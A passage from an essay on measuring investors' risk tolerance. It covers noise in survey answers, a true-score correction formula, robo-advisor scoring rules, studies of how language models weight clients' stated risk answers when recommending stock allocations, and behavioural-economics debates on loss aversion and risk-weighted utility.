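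Greater pessimism about stocks could have changed the ratings, but the clients also became more cautious about a lottery with fixed odds, an even chance of €10,000 or nothing. The average client would have given up €973 of the lottery's €5,000 expected value for certainty in 2007, and €2,215 in 2009. Clients who had lost no money in the crash changed as much as the others. Guiso and colleagues think fear is the most likely explanation. They tested this on students by showing some of them a five-minute torture scene from a horror film. Those who watched it demanded a 27% larger premium for taking a gamble than those who didn't, and the whole effect came from people who dislike horror films. The experiment can't prove that fear changed the bank clients, but it shows that a passing emotion can shift measures of risk tolerance by a meaningful amount.

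By contrast, the average American answer on the SCF's four-point scale barely moved over the same two years, from 1.72 to 1.83, although a stable average can hide changes in opposite directions. The Italian sample included only clients with at least €10,000 at one bank, and only about a third of those the researchers contacted in 2009 agreed to a second interview. So the Italian study is good evidence that a crisis can change attitudes sharply, but not that every crisis does so everywhere.

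Past stock returns can also have a lasting effect on risk tolerance. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used SCF data from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Recent returns had the most influence. NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of an earlier version, adds that the effect fades very slowly. People who had experienced low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so their low stated tolerance may partly reflect a forecast about stocks, which an advisor could reasonably discuss with them.

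Sahm had the best data for separating lasting differences between people from changes in each person over time, with 18,625 answers to the income gambles from 12,003 people aged 45 to 70. Of the variation that Sahm could link to people's characteristics and circumstances, 73% came from persistent differences between them. Risk tolerance fell by about 1.7% with each year of age and rose by about 9% for every ten-point rise in an index of consumer sentiment, though the effect of sentiment disappeared within a year. Between October 1992 and February 2000, sentiment rose enough to raise risk tolerance by 36%. By Merton's formula, that would take a client from 39% in stocks to 53%. Yao and Curl (2011), in *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?*, used the same survey and found that risk tolerance tends to rise and fall with the market.

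Evidence is mixed on whether personal events change risk tolerance. Sahm found no statistically clear effect of losing a job or becoming seriously ill in the full sample, but among people who took part in every wave, risk tolerance fell by 15% after a serious diagnosis. Banks, Bassoli and Mammi studied 14 European countries in *Changing Attitudes to Risk at Older Ages* (2019) and attributed about half of the decline in risk tolerance with age to health shocks, retirement, and widowhood or other marital changes. The bold near-retiree could sincerely want substantial risk at 62 and feel differently after stopping work.

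Random response error was larger than any of these effects in Sahm's data. Its standard deviation was more than twice that of the stable differences between people that Sahm's variables could not explain. But Sahm counted every unexplained change as error, so that figure may include real but short-lived changes in risk tolerance.

For the SCF's question, a rough calculation can separate noise from real change. When answers have the same spread on both occasions, the variance of the change is proportional to 1 − ρ, which is 0.53 over the two years. If the question's short-term reliability is between 0.57 (the Basel–Berlin financial rating) and 0.68 (the average for self-ratings in that study), noise alone would contribute between 0.43 and 0.32, or roughly 80% to 60% of the total. The higher share seems more plausible because the 0.68 average includes questionnaires with several items. The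 comparison is imperfect because the Basel–Berlin participants were all young adults and used a different scale.

### Estimating the attitude behind an answer

An advisor who knows that answers are noisy can combine a client's answer with what similar people tend to say. The educational psychologist Truman Kelley described the basic method in the 1920s, and Bakshi and colleagues extend it to use facts about the client:

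**estimate = m + λ × (answer − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)**

Here *m* is the answer predicted from facts such as the client's age, education, income and wealth. R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts explain, and λ (lambda) is the weight the advisor gives to the difference between the client's answer and *m*. At λ = 1 the advisor uses the client's answer unchanged, and at λ = 0 the advisor ignores it.

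The formula for λ comes from dividing up the variation in answers. In the SCF, ρ = 0.47, so true attitudes account for 47% of the variation and noise for the other 53%. The facts explain 21% of the variation, all of it in the true part because facts cannot predict random noise. That leaves 26% as genuine differences that the facts don't explain. Among people with identical facts, the variation in answers is 26% + 53% = 79% of the total, and the genuine share of it is λ = 26/79 = 0.33.

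On a scale from 1 (refusing all risk) to 4 (taking substantial risks), the cautious saver answers 1. If the facts predict 2, the advisor should count about a third of the difference between the answer and the prediction, which gives an estimate of 2 + 0.33 × (1 − 2) = 1.67. The bold near-retiree answers 4, and if the facts also predict 2, the estimate is about 2.66. Both estimates move from the client's answer toward the prediction, and the near-retiree's moves further because that answer started further away.

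The result depends heavily on ρ. This table keeps R² at 0.21 and both predictions at 2:

| Assumed reliability (ρ) | Weight on the answer (λ) | Cautious saver, who answers 1 | Bold near-retiree, who answers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.66 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 2.91 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 3.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.49 |

An advisor who asks more questions can justifiably give the client's answers more weight. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the average of three equally good questions about the same attitude would have a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for one. Averaging cuts the noise from 0.53 to about 0.18 and leaves the genuine 0.26 unchanged, so λ rises to 0.60. If the saver's average answer were still 1, the estimate would fall to 1.40.

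The method rests on several assumptions:

- each answer is the client's attitude plus random noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude;
- the noise is also unrelated to the facts about the client;
- the retest correlation measures reliability, so none of the change between the two interviews was real;
- the four answers are equally spaced, so that moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 3 to 4.

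The SCF data probably violate the third assumption because of the crisis. If so, 0.47 is too low and the formula gives clients' answers too little weight. The first assumption is also doubtful at the ends of the scale, where both example clients are. Someone whose true attitude is 1 can only err upward, because 1 is the lowest answer. Bakshi and colleagues partly addressed these problems by treating the four answers as rough bands on a continuous scale, which raised λ to 0.40.

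Even if every assumption held, 1.67 would be a best guess with a wide margin of error. About 17% of the original variation would remain unexplained after the advisor used both the answer and the facts. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, which is plausible for a scale with an average below 2, the saver's 95% range is roughly 1.0 to 2.3. The saver's original answer may therefore have been accurate. The formula reduces errors across many clients, partly by adjusting some answers that were already accurate.

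It also makes a client's estimate depend on other people. Sahm found men about 14% more risk tolerant than women, so including sex among the facts might improve the predictions. But a man and a woman who gave the same answer could then receive different portfolios, even if both answers were accurate.

The "true score" in this method is roughly the average answer a client would give if an advisor could ask many times without the client remembering. That average can include a lasting mistake. If the saver believes that stock funds regularly go to zero, they will refuse risk every time, and the false belief will look like part of a stable attitude in the retest. The prediction of 2 is based on what similar people say, not on any view about what is good for a 35-year-old with a secure salary. If those people are too cautious as a group, the formula will move the saver's estimated score toward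 their mistake.

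## What robo-advisors and language models do with a client's answer

Based on the SCF figures, an advisor should give a single answer about risk only about a third of the weight it would give a perfect measurement. Few automated advisors do this. Robo-advisors apply whatever scoring rule the firm wrote, and language models treat the answer as close to exact unless told otherwise.

### How robo-advisors score a questionnaire

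Most firms put their questions online but don't publish their scoring rules. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) uses the general investor questionnaire from the brokerage Charles Schwab, partly because Schwab does publish its scoring rule. Two of the seven questions ask how long the client will invest and over how long they will then spend the money, and these produce a time horizon score. The other five produce a risk tolerance score and cover investment knowledge, willingness to take risk, investments the client has owned, reaction to a loss and acceptable outcomes. A higher score on either scale points to a more aggressive profile.

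The method makes some correction through the horizon score. The bold near-retiree needs the money within three years, so they would get a more cautious profile than a 35-year-old who gave the same answers to the other five questions. The cautious saver's 30-year horizon counts in favor of stocks, but a very low risk score presumably still keeps the profile cautious.

The risk tolerance score also measures knowledge and experience, which are the subject of two of its five questions, so a beginner who is happy to take risks still loses points. Cho and colleagues had three older language models fill in the questionnaire while playing different people. When playing someone with no investing experience, the models scored between 5 and 10 on risk tolerance, about the same as when playing a "risk-averse" person. When playing someone with some experience, they scored 20 to 25. The models may have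 been stereotyping beginners, but the scoring method also lowers beginners' scores. A firm may have good reasons to start beginners cautiously, but a low score doesn't show that a beginner dislikes risk.

A firm that scores willingness and capacity separately also needs a way to combine them. FINRA saw firms settle conflicting answers either by averaging them or by using the more conservative one. Suppose a firm rates both qualities from 0 to 10, and gives the saver 0 for willingness and 9 for capacity, and the near-retiree 10 and 3. The choice of rule then makes a large difference:

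| Rule | Cautious saver's score | Bold near-retiree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness alone | 0 | 10 |
| The lower of willingness and capacity | 0 | 3 |
| The average of the two | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Using the lower score corrects the near-retiree's answer heavily and follows the saver's exactly, much as suitability rules do. A firm that uses it therefore corrects only some of its clients, and always toward caution. Averaging corrects both clients, but it puts the saver into stocks they refused and leaves the near-retiree with far more risk than their finances allow.

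Robo-advisors map short questionnaires to portfolios in very different ways, according to a study by Tertilt and Scholz (2018) that Bakshi and colleagues summarize. Within a single service, though, clients can end up with similar portfolios. Research cited in *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) found that a Vanguard service combining software with human advisors improved clients' diversification but made their portfolios more alike.

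### How heavily language models rely on the answer

A language model has no written scoring rule, so researchers have to infer one from its recommendations. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income and savings varied almost independently. They asked four OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client profiles, and measured how much each fact in a profile contributed to the predictions.

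Across most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, with stocks going to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly at all. Ross and Lo also calculated a concentration score by summing the squares of each fact's share of the weight, so a score of 1 means only one fact matters. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78, about what a single fact with 88% of the weight would produce. GPT-5.4 weighted the facts more evenly. Making GPT-4o search the web first cut the concentration score by 65% for cash but raised it by 16% for stocks.

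Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse" and argue that no correct rule for choosing portfolios could depend so heavily on one fact. That goes too far as a claim about theory, because Merton's formula uses only one fact about the client, γ. The objection is stronger for real clients, who have salaries and bills that suitability rules require advisors to consider. The percentages also depend on the invented profiles. If all 1,000 clients had given middling answers about risk, those answers would have carried less weight.

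Bakshi and colleagues avoided invented profiles. They took 800 real households from the SCF panel and described each of them twice to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral. Age, education, income and wealth stayed at their 2007 values. The only difference was the risk answer, which was either the one the person gave in 2007 or the one the same person gave in 2009. For 200 of the households, they also sent identical prompts twice to see how much each model varies by chance. The table shows the average change in the recommended equity share, in percentage points:

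| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The changes are far too large to be explained by chance variation in the models. Telling the models to act as fiduciaries, writing the profile in the client's own voice, and minimizing the models' randomness all made little difference. Ratings from the crash-free Basel–Berlin retest also moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the 2008 crisis isn't the explanation either.

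Some movement in the advice is reasonable, since a new answer is evidence of a new attitude. To find out how much the models were already discounting the answer, Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that people almost always repeat it. Five of the models reacted almost exactly as strongly without this line as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted 89% as strongly without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. The true-score formula would give 33%. If the models treat a "very reliable" answer as they would a known attitude, their advice moves 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should. That multiple depends on the question's true reliability, ρ. It would be 1.1 to 1.5 at ρ = 0.8, which is higher than any single-question retest Bakshi and colleagues know of.

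In a further test, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households to the models eleven times each, once for every risk-tolerance answer from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age or wealth. At 10, the seven models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 but 55% for those aged 60 and over. So the models, like a robo-advisor that uses the lower score, would probably correct the near-retiree part of the way and the saver barely at all. The 55% average is still more than twice the 25% cap worked out earlier.

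Young clients get the least stable advice. In the main test, the recommendation moved by 20 points on average for people under 40 and by 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations also moved more when they did.

Actual portfolios vary much less with stated risk tolerance. Judging by the 2022 SCF, households like the 100 in the test would hold about 26% of their financial assets in stocks if they rated themselves 0, and about 37% if they rated themselves 10. Many households leave old investments alone for years, so their holdings are a poor guide to good advice. But the figures suggest that people who say they want no risk are often still willing to own some stocks, or don't know what their retirement account holds.

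### Warning the model that the answer is noisy

If a model relies too heavily on a noisy answer, the obvious remedy is to tell it that the answer is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the question are not very reliable and that about four people in ten choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note reduced the average change in advice by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

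It also changed how much risk the models recommended. They recommended an average of 22% in stocks for clients who had refused all financial risk, up from 4%. For the saver's $60,000, that would be $13,200 instead of $2,400. For clients who gave the two boldest answers, the recommended stock share fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Because cautious answers are common, the average recommended share rose by 3 to 9 points for six of the models.

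The true-score formula, which moves each client toward what their own circumstances predict, would have shifted the average recommendation by only about two points. The models instead moved everyone toward a similar middling portfolio. They transferred most of the weight they took off the risk answer to the client's age. In Mistral Large 4's advice, the variation due to age doubled, while the variation due to financial assets barely changed.

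A model can use a client's age as a clue to their real attitude to risk, or to judge how large a loss they can bear. A note that clients' answers are noisy justifies only the first use. The recommended percentage doesn't show how the model used age, so a client who asks why the advice changed might not get a true explanation.

Whether the note corrects a client or overrides them depends on what the client meant. Suppose Ana and Ben are both 35 and both choose "not willing to take any financial risks". Ana thought the question was about gambling on single companies, and on another day would have chosen "average financial risks", one level up. On average, the models' advice changes by about 26 percentage points per level, so her real attitude corresponds to roughly 30% in stocks. The 22% she gets is much closer to that than 4% would be, so the note has corrected an error.

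Ben meant what he said and would give the same answer every year. The note overrides that answer by moving him to 22% in stocks as well, and a 40% fall would cost him about 9% of savings he had asked not to risk. Both clients filled in the form identically, so the model cannot tell them apart. Bakshi and colleagues make the same point, and add that it is for the client to say how much risk they are willing to take. Ben's portfolio would also conflict with the EU's suitability rules.

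Asking for more information can help, depending on the questions. Bakshi and colleagues also gave the models people's answers to three of the Basel–Berlin study's questions about specific investments. The extra answers steadied the advice from six of the models, but also made different clients' portfolios more alike, so the advice was no steadier relative to the differences between people. They also lowered the average recommendation by 6 to 12 points. In a scripted test, asking the client which of two conflicting answers they meant worked far better.

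### How human advisors compare

Human advisors seem to rely much less on the client's answer than language models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Rumpf and co-authors in which a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisors, both professional and lay.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to others. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2015 survey of 424 independent German advisors and 450 lay people with basic financial knowledge. Each participant read descriptions of five fictional investors, covering 14 characteristics, and decided how much of each investor's retirement savings to put in risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, recommending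 less risk for older, more risk-averse and less experienced investors, and more for those with higher incomes.

Real clients' portfolios vary with who advises them. In a 2017 study of Canadian advisors, Foerster and co-authors found that advisors did respond to clients' risk tolerance and age. However, as Rumpf and colleagues report, the advisor's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the clients' characteristics combined. Baeckström and Matkovskyy studied 190 private bankers in Western Europe and found that clients tended to hold more stocks when their bankers did. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) found that bankers' risk scores for the same ten client cases varied more than those of two early chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Bard.

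A human advisor's weaker response to the answer doesn't show that the advisor is sensibly allowing for noise, because an advisor who gives every client a version of the advisor's own portfolio will also hardly react when a client changes an answer. The client's portfolio depends heavily on which advisor they happen to meet or, if they use a language model, on which box they happen to tick.

The advice a client gets also depends on which model they use. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, put the same portfolio problem to leading models across 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice barely varied by country, even when the explanations referred to local conditions, but it did vary by model. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 1,000 hypothetical investors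 and also found that identical clients could get different advice.

### Too cautious, or closer to theory?

Many people who ask a chatbot about investing never answer a formal risk question. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to write prompts describing their finances and asking for spending and investing advice. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-5.2, updating the facts in them as simulated people aged, and calculated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life.

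The advice would move most respondents closer to life-cycle theory, in which people plan saving and investing around their income and needs over a whole lifetime. Almost everyone would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and would hold a smaller share in stocks after age 45. Virtually everyone would have more than $10,000 saved by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. The details of the advice fitted the theory less well. For instance, it favored round numbers and let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them.

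People's wording influenced the advice even when they weren't asked about risk. When a prompt mentioned uncertainty about the economy, GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer stocks. It also recommended fewer stocks to women than to men. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the researchers added "I am a man" or a female equivalent to otherwise identical prompts, so the model was also responding to the client's sex.

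King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study that seems to point the other way. In the published version of their paper, Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared the 190 bankers with nine language models. Each chose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients, and most of the models chose safer portfolios than the bankers did. Over 20 years, £100,000 invested on the most cautious model's advice would grow to about £189,100 (3.2% a year), compared with £230,700 (4.3% a year) for the average human recommendation. A typical 1% annual fee would reduce the bankers' result to £190,300, removing nearly all of their advantage.

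King's College London describes the models as too cautious because the safer portfolios reduced long-term volatility very little. In the 2025 version of the paper, moving one portfolio down the scale lowered returns by about one percentage point a year and changed ten-year volatility by only about a third of a point. That is a good argument for a client with decades to invest, but it is less persuasive for the near-retiree, who may have to sell after one bad year. The bankers' recommendations are also a weak standard for comparison because they partly reflected the bankers' own taste for risk. The bankers made them in late 2019 and early 2020, and more than a third of their real clients had over $30 million.

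The two findings are compatible because they compare AI advice with different baselines. Suppose a household holds 10% in stocks, a chatbot recommends 45% and a private banker would recommend 60%. The chatbot's advice raises the household's risk, as Choukhmane and colleagues found, but is still more cautious than the banker's. Whether AI advice is more cautious than a banker's also depends on the model. Some of the newer models in the King's study took more risk than the bankers, and one version of GPT-5.2, the main model in Choukhmane and colleagues' work, closely matched the bankers' overall mix of recommendations.

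Moving people closer to life-cycle theory is also fairly easy. The SAFE paper concludes that the models follow ordinary retail advice rather than academic finance, and ignore what a household owns and owes even when the prompt includes it. Standard retail advice, such as holding less in stocks with age, is an improvement for someone who has never invested, even when it isn't tailored to them.

A portfolio with a sensible equity share can still be risky if the stocks are poorly chosen. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports on a working paper in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage a hypothetical household's investments. All four recommended only a few assets and favored large technology companies that were getting a lot of media attention. Choukhmane and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mostly recommended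 diversified funds, perhaps because their respondents asked for general guidance. A saver who agreed to put 39% in stocks and then bought shares in only five companies would be taking far more risk than the percentage suggests.

The advice the saver gets may depend mainly on whether they mention their attitude to risk. If they typed only their age, salary and savings, a current model would probably recommend a substantial holding of stocks, as GPT-5.2 did for nearly everyone in the simulation. It would probably recommend almost no stocks if they added that they were not willing to take any financial risks.

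## When an attitude to risk counts as a mistake

Some people who refuse all financial risk understand stock funds well but still hate the prospect of a loss. An advisor who puts them into stocks anyway is overriding their preference. Others refuse because they mistakenly think stock funds regularly go to zero, and an advisor can correct that belief without overriding a preference.

### Five explanations for one answer

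A client's refusal to take risk can have at least five different causes, and each has a counterpart in clients who want to take a lot of risk.

| Explanation | Cautious saver | Bold near-retiree | Does correcting it override a preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taste | Knows the odds and dislikes the chance of a loss | Knows the odds and thinks the chance of growth is worth it | Yes |
| A false belief | Thinks stock funds regularly go to zero | Thinks stocks always recover within a year or two | No |
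| A narrow frame | Judges a 30-year investment by its worst single year | Wants to win back last year's losses and forgets that the account must soon pay the bills | Not if the client prefers the wider view after seeing it |
| A practical obstacle | Would like some stocks but finds choosing a fund daunting | Has an old account full of stocks and doesn't want the bother of changing it | No |
| A slip | Thought the question was about gambling on single companies | Noticed "substantial returns" and skipped "substantial financial risks" | No |

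A client's attitude to risk is a taste if the client knows the facts, has looked at the whole decision, faces no hassle and means the answer. An advisor who changes the portfolio against a taste replaces what the client wants with what the advisor wants. Correcting for missing facts, a narrow view of the decision, hassle or an answer the client didn't mean helps clients get something they already want.

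Slips are the easiest to fix, because the advisor can ask again. Single answers about risk are noisy, and people often revise conflicting choices once they see the conflict, as *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) found with American students. The explanations can also overlap. Someone who has avoided stocks for years because of the paperwork may come to see themselves as cautious.

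### Beliefs about stocks

Egan, Mackay and Yang, in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios*, studied American workplace retirement plans from 2009 to 2019. They estimate that differences in what investors expect from each asset account for twice as much of the variation in portfolios as differences in risk aversion.

Simple information can change these expectations. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds, and paid them whatever the money was worth a year later. Participants who first saw graphs of past returns put 11 to 12 percentage points more of their money into stocks than those who saw none.

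Almost all of them made this choice in late June and early July 2008, about two months before the stock market collapsed. The graphs were accurate, but they covered only 1971 to 2007 and could not show what would happen afterward. An advisor can confidently explain that a broad fund reaches zero only if every company in it fails. The claim that stocks will beat bonds by 5% a year is much less certain, so a client who doubts it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

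### Rabin's argument about small bets

Expected utility theory attributes risk aversion to extra money being worth less the richer someone is. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) showed that this explanation fails for small bets. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. But someone who maximizes expected utility and would turn down this bet at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

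A version of the proof takes only a few steps:

- Turning down the small bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to this person than the last $100 they own.
- That $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110 they own, because a dollar never matters less to someone who has fewer of them.
- So each $110 step up in wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it.
- Call the last $110 they own one unit. All the steps above it, however many there are, add up to at most 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 10 units.
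- Going down, each step is worth at least 1.1 times the one above. Losing eight steps, or $880, therefore costs at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ = 11.4 units, which no prize can make up for.

The result doesn't depend on refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. Rabin also considers a risk-averse person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, that person would have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

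The same problem appears when we calculate γ. With $60,000 in wealth, the cautious saver would need a γ of about 55 to refuse the $100 bet. By Merton's formula, someone with that γ would hold only about 3% in stocks. They would also take a sure $50,600 over a coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000. Hardly anyone is that cautious about large sums, so the falling value of each extra dollar can't be why people refuse small bets.

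This is a problem for advisors who measure risk tolerance with small gambles. The top prize in the Holt–Laury lotteries is $3.85, and researchers get a plausible γ from them only by ignoring everything else the person owns. Rabin accepts that people's caution about large risks is probably explained in large part by an extra dollar mattering less to them the more they have. Investing retirement savings is a large risk, so his argument doesn't make it irrational to worry about losing them, but it does mean that a client's reaction to losing $100 is poor evidence of how much of a retirement account should be in stocks.

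### Loss aversion

Rabin attributes caution about small bets to loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Someone who counts losses double would value the $100 bet at half of $110 minus half of $200, or −$45, and refuse it. They would still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,000, so the absurd result no longer follows.

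Good experimental evidence supports this. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested a rival explanation, that people treat a 50% chance of winning as if it were smaller. They found the chance that each participant treated as even, such as 63%, and offered the bet at those better odds. They concluded that loss aversion was the only cause of the refusals, and that neither distorted probabilities nor the falling value of each extra dollar contributed.

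Whether loss aversion is a mistake is harder to say. The distress is real, and a client who would lie awake over a 10% fall has a reason to avoid one. But the distress depends on the reference point the client measures losses from, which can change even when the client's prospects don't. Two people with $400,000 can afford the same retirement, even if one had $300,000 last year and the other had $500,000. The one who had $500,000 may feel the loss of $100,000 and gamble to get it back, because people often take more risk when they are trying to recover a loss. The bold near-retiree could be in this position.

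### Looking too often

Loss aversion has a larger effect on people who check their investments often. In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) called the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion" and used it to explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds. In their simulations, investors with typical loss aversion who judged their portfolios once a year would demand roughly the extra return that stocks have historically paid.

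Suppose, as in the saver's example earlier, that stocks return an average of 6% a year above inflation with 18% volatility, and that each year's return is independent of the last. A stock fund would then lose value on about 49% of trading days, in about 40% of years and in about 8% of 30-year periods. Someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain will find the fund miserable if they check it daily but attractive if they judge it over 30 years.

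The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. The colleague refused, but was willing to take 100 such bets together. Rabin notes that the 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Loss aversion can account for both answers. If losses count two and a half times as much as gains, one bet has a value of −$25, but two bets judged by their combined result have a value of +$25.

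Stocks remain risky in the long run. The chance of a loss falls over time, but the worst possible losses get larger. Taking a long view makes stocks more attractive to a loss-averse client mainly because the client no longer counts the many small losses along the way.

Showing the saver a range of 30-year outcomes therefore corrects how they frame the choice without changing how much they dislike losses. If the saver then wants stocks, the advisor hasn't overridden their preferences. But a saver who will open the app every week and feel sick each time has a reason to avoid stocks that a 30-year chart doesn't show.

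### Does looking less often change what people choose?

Most experiments on this question copy a 1997 design by the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. Participants bet over nine rounds on an asset that gains 250% a third of the time and otherwise loses the whole stake. Some set their bet and see the result every round, while others set it for three rounds at a time and see the results together. Those who choose every round usually bet less.

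The experiment closest to real investing found no such effect. Beshears and colleagues paid half of their participants to look at their returns every week and the other half to look every six months. Those who looked less often did not hold significantly more in stocks, and the data were precise enough to rule out more than a small increase. In a follow-up, Beshears and colleagues reproduced the 1997 result with the original asset. The effect disappeared when they changed the returns to a more realistic +25% or −10%, and also when participants had to wait weeks for their results.

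A larger study, *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024), tested 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria with six versions of the game and found the effect again in all six. Four of them used returns of +25% and −10%. In the most realistic version, which had compound returns over 30 rounds, students who decided three rounds at a time invested 12 percentage points more. So the 1997 result probably doesn't depend on an extreme asset. But the students typically spent ten minutes on the task and earned about €2.50, so the study can't show what happens when people wait weeks or months for results.

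Some of the disagreement may come from the 1997 design, which changes both how often people see results and how often they can revise their decisions. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied these separately in two studies and found that the effect came from how often people could revise their decisions. That fits the year-long experiment, in which everyone could change their portfolio at any time.

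If this is right, a robo-advisor won't make clients much bolder by sending fewer statements. Limiting how often they can change their portfolios might, but that restricts them and is much harder to describe as correcting a mistake.

### Can extra weight on bad outcomes be rational?

So far, a refusal to hold any stocks has looked hard to justify, since no finite γ produces it. The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way to defend it. In risk-weighted expected utility, the theory Buchak set out in a 2013 book, a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

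**value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]**

Here *u* is the utility of an outcome, *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and the function *r* gives the weight this person puts on a chance of improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 25%.

If every dollar is worth the same to the client, the coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000 is worth $75,000 under expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth $50,000 + 0.25 × $50,000 = $62,500, so the client is cautious even though they value each extra dollar equally.

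The theory also allows the common answers to Allais's puzzle. If $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the sure million scores 1 and the gamble that might pay $5 million scores 0.99. In the other pair, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02. Most people choose the higher-scoring option in each pair, so their choices are consistent. Buchak argues that reasonable people can differ about how much a chance of the best outcome should count against the security of a decent worst one, because neither how much a person wants each outcome nor how likely it is determines that weighting.

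This could make the saver's answer coherent. Suppose a stock fund has an even chance of gaining 24% or losing 12% in a year, which gives the same 6% average and 18% volatility as before. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the fund is worth −12% + 0.25 × 36% = −3%, compared with 1% from the safe asset, so the saver should hold no stocks.

But this result comes from judging the fund one year at a time. If the saver applies the same *r* to the final outcome after 30 years, $60,000 invested in the fund is worth about as much as a guaranteed $176,000, while the safe asset would produce only $81,000. Buchak's theory can justify the saver's strong dislike of bad outcomes, but not judging a retirement fund by a single year.

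The example also leads to a standard objection to the theory, that people who follow it can't always stick to their plans. On these figures, the saver would want the fund when there are five years to go, intending to hold it to the end. A year later, they would want to sell, even if nothing unexpected had happened. Defenders reply that a sensible person can foresee this and plan around it.

Critics also argue that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. In Allais's puzzle, both options in one pair include an 89% chance of $1 million, and this shared chance changes what people choose. Buchak replies that a gamble has to be judged as a whole, and that a guaranteed million changes the whole gamble. Others defend expected utility because it does better on average over many gambles. That argument is stronger for an insurance company than for someone who will retire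 once.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so an advisor who treats extra weight on bad outcomes as an error in itself is taking a side. The experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues suggests that such weighting isn't what makes people refuse small bets, but this doesn't resolve the dispute, because Buchak's claim is about what a rational person may do with any bet, including a large one.

### What employees do when the default changes

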